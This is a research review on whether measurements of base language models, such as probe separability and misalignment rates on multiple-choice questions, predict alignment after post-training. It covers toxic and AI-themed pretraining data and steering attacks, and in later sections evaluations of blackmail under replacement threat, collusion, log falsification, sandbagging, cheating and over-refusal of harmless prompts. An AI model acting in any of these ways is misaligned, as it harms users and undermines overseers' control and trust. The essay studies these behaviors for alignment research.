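Evidence from larger models also supports the role of frequency, though for facts rather than harm. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied relations such as the one between a musician and an instrument. They approximated the model's recall of each relation with a linear map, then measured how often they could use it to change the model's answer, for example from trumpet to guitar. Success correlated at 0.82 with how often the paired names had appeared together in the pretraining data. Success was nearly perfect once the average pair had appeared together about 1,000 times for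 a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, or about 4,000 times for a 1-billion-parameter one. It made no difference when in training the pairs appeared. The paper did not test toxicity, but if toxicity had a similar threshold, adding toxic text beyond it would do little to improve the model's representation of toxicity.

### Probes on the 4chan models

Li and colleagues then probed two of their Olmo-1B models, one trained only on C4 and the other on the mixture with 25% 4chan text. They used 8,960 Toxigen passages that people had rated for toxicity. For each attention head, they fitted a separate probe on four fifths of the passages and tested it on the rest. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the 4chan model (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The 4chan model also had more heads with especially high probe accuracy, which may matter more than the average because their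 steering method changes only the 30 heads with the highest accuracy.

They also looked up the 50 vocabulary entries closest to each model's toxic direction and counted about 6 toxic words for the clean model and 11 for the 4chan model.

These results fit the proposal, but they don't show that a probe can predict the outcome of post-training. The paper reports SFT and DPO results only for mixtures with up to 20% 4chan text, so the clean model is the only one with both a probe score and a toxicity score after fine-tuning.

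Beyond a certain share of toxic data, base models may keep getting better at recognizing toxicity while becoming harder to align. When Li and colleagues asked the base models whether passages were toxic, the answers kept improving as the share of 4chan data rose, but toxicity after steering or DPO was lowest at 10% or 15% and then rose again. If probe accuracy also keeps rising with the share of toxic data, a developer who chose the model with the best probe score would choose one trained on too much toxic data.

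Even a perfect match would not show that the probe adds anything. In this experiment, the toxicity of the base model's output and its ability to recognize toxicity both rose with the share of 4chan text, at least up to 20%. A developer who preferred the base model with more 4chan text or more toxic output would therefore rank the models the same way as one who used a probe score that rose with both. To show that the representation itself matters, an experiment would need to compare models that are equally toxic but represent toxicity differently.

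The steering results only partly support the last step of the argument, that steering along a cleaner direction does less collateral damage. Weak steering damaged the clean model and the 10% model equally, and it reduced toxicity far more in the 10% model. But stronger steering damaged the 10% model more than the clean model, which a cleaner direction alone doesn't explain.

### Probes on the safety-pretrained models

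Sam and colleagues provide a better test, because they probed models from all four of their training schedules and measured each schedule's safety at three stages. They trained each probe on final-layer activations at the last token of 500 safe and 500 unsafe web texts, labeled by GPT-4o-mini, and averaged the test AUC over five seeds.

Probes separated safe from unsafe text better in models whose safety interventions began earlier. The effect was slight without the harmfulness tags and much clearer with them. It appeared in the first, middle and last layers of both the base and instruction-tuned models. The models' ranking by separability stayed much the same through instruction tuning, unlike their ranking by attack success rate.

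The ranking by separability did not match the models' safety under ordinary sampling, however. Separability was highest for the model with interventions from the start, but the safest base models and the safest instruction-tuned models were those whose interventions began at 20% or 60%. The paper gives enough detail to order four of the six pairs of models by safety after instruction tuning. If separability fell with each later start, as the paper's summary implies, it orders two of these four pairs correctly, which is no better than guessing.

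Linear separability did better at predicting the models' safety after fine-tuning on mathematics. It would rank four of the five known pairs correctly, and the only error would be ranking the 0% model as safer than the 20% model. The base attack success rate ranked three of four known pairs correctly at the same stage. With only four models, neither result means much, but separability did not fail at every stage.

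Separability matched safety most closely under SafeBeam, where the model with interventions from the start was the safest at every stage. This is somewhat expected, because SafeBeam relies on the probability of the harmfulness tag. A transformer calculates the probability of each next token by applying a linear map to its final activations and then normalizing the results, so the score for the harmfulness tag is a kind of linear probe. A final layer that separates harmful from harmless text well therefore gives SafeBeam a better signal.

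Even there, the agreement broke down under the GCG attack. With SafeBeam, starting earlier modestly increased refusals of harmless requests, though one might expect a model that separates harm cleanly to refuse fewer of them. The answers it did give were more often helpful.

*HARC* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B has separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, which differ most in the late layers. Under ordinary sampling, a model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still comply. Sam and colleagues speculate that very early interventions teach shallow safety rules, while a model that has first learned general language and facts absorbs the interventions more deeply. Probe accuracy would not reveal that difference, because a shallow rule can also separate harmful from harmless text.

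### Directions that survive post-training

Other research has found that directions in a base model survive post-training, even directions from early in pretraining. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) followed four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) through 17 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. At each checkpoint, they had the model continue stories about a character called Alex, described as having either the trait or its opposite. They kept the continuations that a judge model rated coherent and in character, then subtracted the average activations for the opposite from those for the trait. Adding the resulting direction to a model's activations should make the model express the trait more.

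Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and directions from base checkpoints still steered the fully post-trained assistant. The earliest directions changed a lot later in pretraining, and their cosine similarity with the direction at the end was only about 0.3. Results were broadly similar for Apertus 8B, a multilingual model, except that directions for evil taken from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on its assistant.

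Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training only adjusts how strongly it is expressed. For prediction, that strength is important because developers want to know how often the assistant will be cruel or sycophantic without steering. In Olmo 3, directions from the base model also steered the versions after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, although steering toward evil and sycophancy became less effective at the DPO stage. Since the same directions work in all these versions, they can't by themselves explain the differences between them.

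The experiment also cannot test prediction, because it follows only one base model and its descendants in each of two families. A test would compare base models with stronger and weaker directions for the same trait and check whether their assistants differed. Even within pretraining, steering strength did not track the base model's own behavior. Directions from checkpoints that rarely managed to portray a trait could steer as strongly as those from later checkpoints that did so reliably.

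It is also unclear which direction a developer would measure. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also extracted directions for evil from dialogues and from short stories. Any two of the three directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, yet each could make the model more evil.

Tsatsos found similar persistence for harmful requests. Each of the four base models had two successors, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Further training rotated the direction that points from harmless to harmful prompts by 17° to 35°, but when Tsatsos applied the base model's probe to the successors unchanged, its AUC on the original prompts changed by at most 0.027. An auditor can therefore keep using the same probe for monitoring when a developer releases a new version. But Tsatsos didn't measure how often any of the models refused, and a probe could keep an AUC of 0.9 whether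 an assistant refuses every harmful request or none.

### Attempts to predict behavior from activations

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, came closer to testing prediction. They gave five instruction-tuned models multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably C, and recorded when each model abandoned a correct answer to follow the cue. Then they ran the same prompts through the corresponding base model and tested whether its activations could be used to distinguish those cases from the ones where the tuned model kept its correct answer.

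Some questions may be harder than others, so a control test used the same questions without the cue. In four of the five families, the cue improved the base model's AUC by only 0.01 to 0.09, while the tuned models' activations beat a random direction by 0.20 to 0.31. The clearest exception was the user's explicit suggestion, where the base activations averaged an AUC of 0.70 with the cue and 0.54 without it. For five other kinds of cue, including irrelevant facts and worked examples with wrong answers, the averages were 0.54 with the cue and 0.52 without it.

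Base activations probably predicted so little because post-training created most of the susceptibility to the cues. Gupta and colleagues could test each stage of Olmo 2 separately. The base model abandoned 5.3% of the answers it could otherwise give correctly, and the model after SFT abandoned 57.7%. In the fifth family, Qwen 2.5, by contrast, the base model followed the cues even more often than the tuned version. According to Gupta and colleagues, its pretraining data included some text written by earlier Qwen assistants, which may have contributed.

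These results are compatible with the early sycophancy direction in Olmo 3. A base model can learn from stories what a flatterer sounds like without tending to change its own answers. However, the study only predicts which prompts will mislead a given assistant, so it remains unclear whether probes can rank base models by how easily they will be misled after they are trained into assistants.

Research on steering has found stronger correlations. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) measured the separation between the two sets of activations used to build each steering direction, dividing the squared distance between their averages by the spread within the sets. Across six instruction-tuned models and 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety, this ratio correlated at 0.76 with how strongly steering changed the model's preferred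 answer. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also found, across 36 datasets, that behaviors with better-separated activations were easier to steer. But *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship across 50 behaviors. It measured the distance between the averages without dividing by the spread, which may explain the disagreement, since two averages can be far apart while the individual activations still overlap.

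All three studies compare different behaviors within existing models. Their results suggest which behaviors a developer will find easy to steer, but choosing a base model requires comparing the same behavior across differently pretrained models.

Bhattarai and Alhanai also give a reason to doubt that separability works through superposition. In artificial data where they knew a concept's true direction, their ratio correlated at 0.91 with how closely the estimated direction matched the true one, but had no correlation (−0.01) with the largest overlap between any two features. Good separation therefore isn't evidence of low overlap in general. This doesn't refute Li and colleagues' account, because their entanglement concerns the overlap of one particular concept.

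Separability can also help an attacker, because anyone with the weights can take a direction that steers a model toward safety and use it to steer the model the other way. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025) modified chat models to make harmful and harmless prompts harder to distinguish with probes, and the modified models resisted steering attacks better. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of Qwen assistants that differed only in whether they were trained on 1,000 examples of harmful compliance before the same safety training. Both refused nearly everything afterward. But harmful goals and methods were easier to read from the middle and later layers of the exposed models, and those models became unsafe faster at first when the researchers fine-tuned them on harmful examples again. Their measure differs from probe accuracy, and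 fine-tuning on compliance differs from pretraining on forum posts. Still, a developer who plans to release open weights could not treat easily readable harmful concepts as a good sign.

### The kind of alignability that separability tracks

The evidence supports separability as a predictor mainly for methods that use a linear direction. Probes worked better on Li and colleagues' 25% model than on the clean model, and the 25% model was less toxic under steering. Sam and colleagues' most separable model was the safest under SafeBeam. Neither study shows that probe scores predict how much SFT or DPO will improve a model, and no study here tests them against safety after reinforcement learning.

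Testing this would require many base models, one probe and one post-training pipeline. For *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to 75 one-billion-parameter base models, three pretrained on each of 25 datasets. A researcher could fit the same probe to each base model and check whether its AUC ranks the resulting assistants by how often they comply with jailbreak prompts. The probe would also have to predict compliance better than the base models' toxicity scores, which are easier to obtain and don't require access to activations.

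## Pretraining on texts about aligned and misaligned AI

The studies so far mostly varied how much toxic or harmful text a base model learned from. Web text also contains a lot of writing about AI, from films about murderous robots to technical papers on how a model might deceive its developers. Developers usually tell an assistant that it is an AI, so this writing could influence how it behaves. Tice and colleagues pretrained models on different amounts and kinds of text about AI, gave them all the same post-training, and asked them the same questions before and after.

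They use Alex Turner's term "self-fulfilling misalignment" for the harmful version of this effect, in which descriptions of misaligned AI in the training data make the model less aligned. They also define a model's "alignment prior" as the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviors that a base model draws from when a prompt gives it a particular persona. The same base model can have different alignment priors as an AI assistant and as a character in a novel, so a base model's score applies only to the persona in the prompt.

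### Four models and two sets of questions

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The main comparison covers four models:

- The unfiltered model trained on this text as it was.
- The filtered model trained on text from which a blocklist had removed most mentions of AI.
- The misalignment-upsampled model trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents in which an AI faces a difficult choice and takes the misaligned action. These made up about 1% of its tokens.
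- The alignment-upsampled model got the same amount of synthetic text, but the AI takes the aligned action.

The blocklist removed any document with a term such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "large language models", and any document that combined a word for an intelligent machine with a negative word such as "manipulates". Tice and colleagues wanted it to catch all 230 of their labeled examples of misaligned AI, even if it also removed harmless text. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, and technical terms such as "machine learning" were among the most common triggers. The filter therefore removed neutral technical writing as well as frightening stories, so the filtered model's score doesn't isolate the effect of negative portrayals.

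Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the 4,174 test questions based on published writing on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, the model is designing its own successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The misalignment rate is the share of questions on which the model picks the misaligned action, averaged over four wordings of the prompt with the options in both orders.

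The 2,671 Article questions come from blog posts, essays and podcast transcripts, and the 1,503 Textbook questions come from an introductory textbook on AI safety. The synthetic documents retell the Article scenarios in forms such as news reports, lectures and science fiction, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The team generated no documents for the Textbook questions, so these questions test whether the effect carries over to new scenarios.

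Guessing or always choosing the first option gives a rate of 50%. On the Article questions, the misalignment-upsampled base model scored 50.8%. The unfiltered base model scored 44.7% and had the strongest tendency to choose an option by its position. Rates this close to 50% may reflect a lack of consistent preference rather than a leaning toward misalignment.

### Which differences survived

Tice and colleagues post-trained the models with SFT on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on about 260,000 pairs of answers. They followed the recipe for Olmo 3's chat models but left out reinforcement learning. They tested the resulting assistants with several system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation), including the HHH prompt, which says that the model is a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant. The table gives misalignment rates in percent.

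| Model | Article: base | Article: after, no system prompt | Article: after, HHH | Textbook: base | Textbook: after, no system prompt | Textbook: after, HHH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 34.9 | 33.5 | 39.6 | 29.2 | 31.3 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 30.8 | 27.7 | 21.7 | 24.6 | 23.1 |
| Misalignment-upsampled | 50.8 | 26.9 | 20.9 | 40.1 | 19.0 | 14.5 |
| Alignment-upsampled | 9.2 | 13.2 | 9.3 | 5.9 | 9.6 | 7.1 |

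The alignment-upsampled model had the lowest rate in every column. The misalignment-upsampled model was the worst of the four before post-training and the second best after it, ahead of the filtered and unfiltered models. Four of the six pairs of models kept their order, so Kendall's tau was 0.33 for both sets of questions and both prompts.

The next table gives gap retention on the Article questions. The base gap is the first model's rate minus the second's, in percentage points.

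| Pair | Base gap | Gap retention, no system prompt | Gap retention, HHH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered and alignment-upsampled | 21.7 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Unfiltered and alignment-upsampled | 35.5 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Misalignment-upsampled and alignment-upsampled | 41.6 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Unfiltered and filtered | 13.8 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Misalignment-upsampled and filtered | 19.9 | −0.20 | −0.34 |
| Misalignment-upsampled and unfiltered | 6.1 | −1.31 | −2.07 |

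The last row looks dramatic partly because the base gap was small. The misalignment-upsampled model scored 6 points worse than the unfiltered one before post-training and 8 points better after it, or 13 points better with the HHH prompt. On the Textbook questions, the two base models differed by only half a point, so their gap retention of about −20 means very little, although the finished assistants differed by 10 points.

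A developer who used the base score to choose among all four models would have picked the alignment-upsampled model, which became the best assistant. Choosing among the other three, the developer would have picked the filtered model, which after post-training was about 4 points worse than the misalignment-upsampled one, or 7 points worse with the HHH prompt.

The system prompt also seems to affect how much of the filter's benefit remains after post-training. The base prompts began by stating that the model was an artificial intelligence, so the closest match after post-training is the system prompt "You are an AI assistant." With that prompt, the unfiltered model scored 41.0% on the Article questions and the filtered one 31.4%, a gap retention of 0.70 instead of 0.30. Under the HHH prompt, which also describes the model as an AI assistant but adds that it is honest and harmless, less than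 half of the filter's benefit remained.

This reminder raised the unfiltered model's rate by 6 points but hardly changed the filtered model's. It also hardly changed the misalignment-upsampled model's rate, which was 26.9% without the reminder and 26.8% with it. Self-fulfilling misalignment would explain the difference between the unfiltered and filtered models, since the filtered model was trained on so little text about AI. But it would not explain the result for the misalignment-upsampled model, which was trained on the most text about misbehaving AI.

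Tice and colleagues also gave the same models TRAIT, a multiple-choice personality test that includes questions on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Among the base models, the alignment-upsampled one scored lower on Machiavellianism and psychopathy than the unfiltered and misalignment-upsampled ones, but post-training removed most of these differences. Base scores can therefore predict one kind of behavior after a given post-training pipeline but not another, even when both tests are multiple-choice and use the same models.

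### The model that changed places

Tice and colleagues suggest that the misalignment-upsampled model improved so much for the same reason as Li and colleagues' 4chan models, in which early exposure to bad behavior may have made that behavior easier to target in post-training. That could explain some of the improvement, but the model's misalignment rate had already fallen substantially before post-training, during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining (about 8.4 billion tokens), while the training data still contained the same share of misaligned documents. Tice and colleagues found no obvious error in their setup and have no explanation for this drop.

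The team also added multiple-choice practice to the data during midtraining. The earlier score may partly reflect that the model hadn't yet learned to answer such questions, though this wouldn't explain why the drop stood out in this model.

The reversal also depends on when in training the synthetic misaligned documents appear. Tice and colleagues trained versions that received these documents only during midtraining, or only in a short extra stage after it. These models became much more misaligned before post-training and remained more misaligned than the unfiltered model afterward.

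### Adding the documents later

The table gives misalignment rates on the Article questions for the three schedules. The two late schedules used about 500 million tokens of synthetic text, compared with 5.5 billion for the models that had it throughout. The extra stage also repeated 500 million tokens of midtraining data.

| Documents | When the model saw them | Base | After, no system prompt | After, HHH |
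|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Throughout | 9.2 | 13.2 | 9.3 |
| Aligned | Midtraining only | 6.0 | 24.2 | 13.8 |
| Aligned | Extra stage only | 0.9 | 15.2 | 9.4 |
| Misaligned | Throughout | 50.8 | 26.9 | 20.9 |
| Misaligned | Midtraining only | 67.2 | 44.6 | 42.3 |
| Misaligned | Extra stage only | 73.5 | 45.7 | 42.6 |

In the base models, documents seen later in training had a stronger effect in both directions, even though there were far fewer of them. Among the three models trained on aligned documents, the one that saw them throughout had the highest rate before post-training but the lowest after it. Without a system prompt, the gap retention for its advantage over the unfiltered model was 0.61, compared with 0.45 for the model that saw them in the extra stage and 0.28 for the one that saw them only in midtraining.

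Tice and colleagues conclude that adding the documents only in midtraining captures most of the benefit. That holds with the HHH prompt, where the midtraining version kept about 80% of the full version's improvement over the unfiltered model, but without a system prompt it kept only about half. The extra stage kept roughly 90% or more in both cases, so it looks like the better choice for a developer who already has a base model.

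The schedules differ in both the timing and the amount of synthetic text, so these results don't show which of the two made the difference. They do show that recently learned text can strongly affect a base model's score while affecting the assistant less. A developer who measured a base model right after a burst of documents about aligned AI would get a low rate, such as 0.9%, and greatly underestimate the assistant's rate.

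The tables also include three models trained with both the filter and aligned documents, bringing the total to eleven. When the assistants have no system prompt, the base rate orders 46 of the 55 possible pairs correctly (Kendall's tau of 0.67). This is one of the better results for a base metric so far, but it comes mostly from large differences between groups of models. Among the six models trained on aligned documents, the base rate orders only 8 of 15 pairs correctly, no better than guessing. Their base rates are all between 0.9% and 9.2%, near the bottom of the test's range, while their final rates range from 11.9% to 24.2%. Several of the eleven models also share a pretraining run, so they are not eleven independent tests.

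### After further fine-tuning

In Maini and colleagues' study, harmless training on mathematics brought back a difference that instruction tuning had hidden. Tice and colleagues looked for the same effect by fine-tuning their assistants on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. Each assistant kept roughly the misalignment rate it had at the end of post-training, rather than returning to its base model's behavior.

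The misalignment-upsampled model's result is the most informative, because post-training had lowered its rate by 24 points without a system prompt, and elasticity would predict that the extra training would reverse much of that drop. Post-training had barely changed the filtered model's rate, so there was little to reverse. The two studies' results may differ because they measured different behaviors. Mathematics training may have made Maini and colleagues' models less likely to refuse, but the upsampled and filtered models were tested on choosing between two described actions, which doesn't depend on refusing. The extra training also included the kind of multiple-choice questions that these models had been trained on since midtraining, which may have kept their answers stable.

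Training on harmful advice had a much larger effect. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on bad answers about one narrow topic starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports recommendations, then had GPT-4o score their replies to open-ended questions. They counted a reply as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

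All four models developed emergent misalignment after fine-tuning on each of the three datasets, and no kind of pretraining was consistently better than the others. After training on the financial advice, the alignment-upsampled model recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. Its low misalignment rate, both before and after post-training, did not predict how it would respond to this kind of fine-tuning. O'Brien, a co-author of the study, later wrote that the team was trying to make personas more robust by explaining away misbehavior during training. The results so far were modestly positive, O'Brien wrote, but the method wasn't ready for production.

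### How much the questions measure

Each Article question had thousands of matching documents, so the alignment-upsampled model may have just learned the answers. Tice and colleagues reply that the model did as well on the Textbook questions, where the base rate fell from 39.6% to 5.9%. This rules out simple memorization. But Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets in the same two-option format, and both cover deception, power-seeking and resistance to oversight. In both, the aligned action is often to report to human overseers or wait for their approval. The Textbook questions therefore test new situations more than new kinds of behavior.

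Another experiment suggests that the synthetic documents' similarity to the test matters. The team replaced them with fiction about admirable AI characters, including public-domain novels rewritten to give the hero a loyal AI companion. These stories worked much less well. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that this similarity may be the main reason for the difference, though they also point out that much of a story is plot and scenery rather than AI behavior.

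Tice and colleagues' test is also multiple-choice. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber argue in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* that this format is poor at testing what models generate and doesn't match how people use them. A model could choose the aligned option and still deceive someone in a long task. Tice and colleagues accept that their test is simple and say that models of this size can't handle more realistic tasks. They trained several weak models instead of a few stronger ones to compare more kinds of pretraining data.

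They also checked the questions by testing GPT-5.2 and the models with emergent misalignment. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time with the HHH prompt and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. The models with emergent misalignment scored much higher than before, which suggests that the test can detect at least some real changes in behavior. The GPT-5.2 result mainly shows that the intended answer is obvious to a capable model. A capable assistant could therefore score near zero regardless of how it would behave in practice, so the test would be of little use for comparing stronger models.

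The format allows the same test to be run before and after post-training. Lack of skill can't explain the alignment-upsampled model's low rate, because a model that didn't understand the questions would score close to 50%.

### One run per condition

Tice and colleagues trained each model once, using about 20,000 GPU hours ($35,000). Their margins of error, mostly 1 or 2 points, measure only how much the score varies with the wording of the prompt. A second pretraining run on the same data could give a different score. In defense of single runs, they cite earlier research that found training to be surprisingly stable across random seeds, and say that they also tested checkpoints throughout midtraining. The models trained with synthetic documents throughout also received their training data in a different order, so the AI text was not quite the only difference.

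This uncertainty matters less for the benefit of aligned documents, which is large and appeared in two models pretrained separately from the start, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. Their final rates without a system prompt were 15.6% and 13.2%, less than half the unfiltered model's. The misalignment-upsampled model's improvement is less certain because it comes from a single run and neither of the late schedules reproduced it. The filter's remaining 4-point benefit without a system prompt is small enough to be chance.

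### Post-training aimed at other harms

Without a system prompt, the alignment-upsampled model got slightly worse during post-training, and its misalignment rate on the Article questions rose from 9.2% to 13.2%. With the HHH prompt, its rate hardly changed. The models trained on the late schedules worsened much more, and the rate for the model trained on aligned documents only in midtraining rose from 6.0% to 24.2%.

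Tice and colleagues blame a mismatch between the synthetic documents and the post-training data. The documents are about deception, power-seeking and loss of control. The safety examples in post-training, about 5% of the SFT set, mostly teach the model to handle toxic requests, dangerous requests and jailbreaks. The mismatch explains why post-training did little to lower the rate, but not why the rate rose. Training on two million conversations about other subjects may have weakened what the model had learned from the documents. That would fit the larger losses when the model had learned from them recently, but the study didn't test this explanation.

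The same mismatch makes it hard to know how far the main result applies. If post-training had directly taught the models to accept oversight and avoid deception, it might have brought all four models' scores close to zero and removed the differences between them. Tice and colleagues say the mismatch complicates a comparison between alignment pretraining and ordinary post-training but doesn't affect their finding that text about AI influences behavior. That is reasonable for a causal claim about the text, but the mismatch matters for prediction because the gap retention of 0.61 comes from post-training that largely didn't target the behavior being measured.

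Results from other assistants the team tested suggest that aligned documents aren't the only way to get a low rate. Without a system prompt, the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 7B scored 15.2% on the Article questions and its predecessor, Olmo 2 7B, scored 17.3%, close to the alignment-upsampled model's 13.2%. With the HHH prompt, Olmo 2 scored 7.7%, lower than the alignment-upsampled model. These models had different pretraining and fuller post-training, so the comparison doesn't show whether pretraining or post-training lowered their rates.

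The pipeline also left out reinforcement learning, now a large part of post-training at the leading companies. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* trained a model similar to o4-mini on the same synthetic documents and found that the effects mostly faded after reasoning training.

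## Behavioral differences that fade during post-training

Post-training erased a safety difference between base models in Llama 2, one of the first widely used families of open chat models. Meta's paper *Llama 2* (2023) gives scores for four model sizes before and after post-training. The training included demonstrations of safe answers to adversarial prompts, followed by reinforcement learning with a reward model for safety.

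In the table, toxicity is the percentage of continuations of Toxigen prompts that a classifier judged toxic. Truthfulness is the percentage of answers that were both true and informative on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Size | Toxicity: base | Toxicity: chat | Truthfulness: base | Truthfulness: chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 21.25 | 0.00 | 33.29 | 57.04 |
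| 13B | 26.10 | 0.00 | 41.86 | 62.18 |
| 34B | 21.19 | 0.02 | 43.45 | 67.20 |
| 70B | 24.60 | 0.01 | 50.18 | 64.14 |

The base models' toxicity scores span 4.9 points, but the chat models' scores span only 0.02. The chat models' ranking therefore depends on one or two toxic continuations in 10,000, so the Kendall's tau of −0.5 between the base and chat rankings is uninformative. On truthfulness, where the chat models' scores were further apart, five of the six pairs of models kept their order (a tau of 0.67), and 42% of the gap between the 7B and 70B models remained.

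Meta deliberately left toxic text in the pretraining data, partly because it had observed that models trained on less filtered data needed fewer examples to become acceptably safe. Li and colleagues' later results for 4chan text agree with this observation.

Other developers' post-training lowered toxicity much less than Meta's did. In Meta's comparison of 7B models, tuning lowered Falcon's toxicity score from 14.53 to 7.89 and MPT's from 22.32 to 16.33, while Llama 2's fell from 21.25 to 0.00. After tuning, Llama 2 was the least toxic of the three, even though Falcon had the least toxic base model.

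The choice of fine-tuning data can also turn a small gap between models into a large one. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) fine-tuned the original LLaMA 7B and 13B models on 14 instruction datasets or mixtures. On its version of the Toxigen test, the base models produced toxic text 85.4% and 82.6% of the time. (Meta measured about 23% for the same two models, so the levels in the two papers aren't comparable.) After training on a dataset called Baize, the 13B model was 36 points less toxic than the 7B model. After training on a mixture of human-written datasets, it was 25 points more toxic. After training on answers written by GPT-4, the rates were 3.9% and 1.2%. The gap in points was nearly the same as between the base models, though both rates were low enough to look like convergence.

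### What a score near zero hides

The Llama 2 chat models still differed in ways that their toxicity scores could not show. *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues, 2024) had the 7B, 13B and 70B models complete 1,792 harmless sentences, such as one in which a man named Mohammed boards a plane. All three gave harmful answers close to 0% of the time, but they refused 19%, 17% and 41% of the time, respectively, and in another 3%, 3% and 9% of cases the refusal itself was harmful. For example, when a sentence said that Mohammed had signed up his children for something, the 70B model declined to suggest activities that might promote violence, but it suggested an art class when the name was John.

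Harder prompts also produced unsafe answers. Meta's raters found safety violations in 4.45% of the 34B chat model's responses to about 2,000 adversarial prompts, although its Toxigen score was 0.02%. *Realistic Evaluation of Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Luong, Le and colleagues, 2024) measured average toxicity of 23.0, 18.3 and 17.9 out of 100 for the 7B, 13B and 70B models on prompts from real conversations that had drawn toxic replies. The researchers chose the prompts partly by how toxic the 7B model's replies were, which probably raised that model's score relative to the other two.

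The base scores did not predict these remaining differences well. The 7B base model was less toxic than the 13B and 70B base models, yet its chat version had the highest toxicity score on Luong and colleagues' prompts.

### Stories about AI, followed by reasoning training

Differences can also become hard to find without any safety training. Korbak, by then at OpenAI, and eight colleagues tested this in March 2026 with the synthetic documents that Tice and colleagues had written about aligned and misaligned AI. They started from a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, and prepared three versions:

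- One trained on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which an AI takes the aligned action.
- One trained on the same number of documents in which the AI takes the misaligned action.
- A baseline that skipped this stage.

All three models then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. The team left out safety training so that it would neither hide nor strengthen the effect of the documents. The models then scored similarly on tests of science and programming, so ability can't easily explain the differences in their behavior.

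| Tests | Aligned and misaligned documents compared | Both compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions | The aligned version did better | The baseline fell in between |
| Seven chat tests | Similar on five, with one clear advantage each way | Equal to or better than the baseline on all seven |
| Agentic tests | No significant difference on average | No significant difference on average |

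On the multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the same order that Tice and colleagues had found when they added the documents late in training. However, the differences between the models were smaller, and all three chose the aligned action much more often than Tice and colleagues' models had. The differences were smaller still on the Textbook questions, for which the documents contain no matching scenarios. High scores leave less room for differences, so part of the shrinkage may have the same cause as in the Llama 2 toxicity scores.

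In one of the seven chat tests, the team had each model write the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations that tended to produce deceptive replies, then used another model to check the reasoning behind that reply for deception. The version trained on aligned documents did better on a test of whether a model threatened with replacement would resort to blackmail. The version trained on misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being in difficult decisions, with prompts from twelve fields such as health and law. One clear result in each direction out of seven tests is weak evidence that either kind of document was better.

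In the agentic tests, the models could secretly break rules, underperform on purpose or cheat on impossible programming problems. The version trained on aligned documents behaved best on two of these tests, one about falsifying logs and one about colluding with another agent, and worst on a test of checking long documents.

OpenAI concludes that the effects of the documents tend to disappear with reasoning training. But it describes no chat or agentic tests from before that training, so the documents may never have changed chat or agentic behavior much. Testing the three versions after a short round of ordinary chat fine-tuning, and again after reasoning training, would show whether a difference existed and then faded.

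### Why the difference might have faded

The results fit the idea that the documents affect only behavior close to what they describe. The gap was largest on questions taken from the same scenarios, smaller on new questions in the same format, and inconsistent or absent elsewhere. But as the tests moved further from the documents, their format also changed, from choosing between two options to writing a reply to carrying out a task. A multiple-choice test about the chat scenarios, or a chat test about the document scenarios, would help separate the effect of format from the effect of distance.

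Training on fiction can affect behavior in situations quite different from those in the stories, so distance can't be a general barrier. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained a base model on stories about AI characters who behave well and on documents about Anthropic's constitution, a statement of the principles its Claude models should follow. None of the stories targeted blackmail, but training on a large and varied set of these texts reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit of the constitution documents also lasted through reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behavior, whereas OpenAI's rewarded only correct answers to reasoning problems.

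The amount of reinforcement learning may also help explain why the differences fade. In OpenAI's experiment, scores on every chat test except blackmail improved with more of this training, and it changed behavior more than the documents did, except on the multiple-choice questions. This is surprising under Korbak's earlier formula, in which rewarding correct mathematics would not change how likely a model is to deceive someone in a chat. In practice, training evidently affects behavior that it doesn't score. But the improvement alone doesn't explain convergence, because the gaps between the three models would stay the same if they all improved by the same amount.

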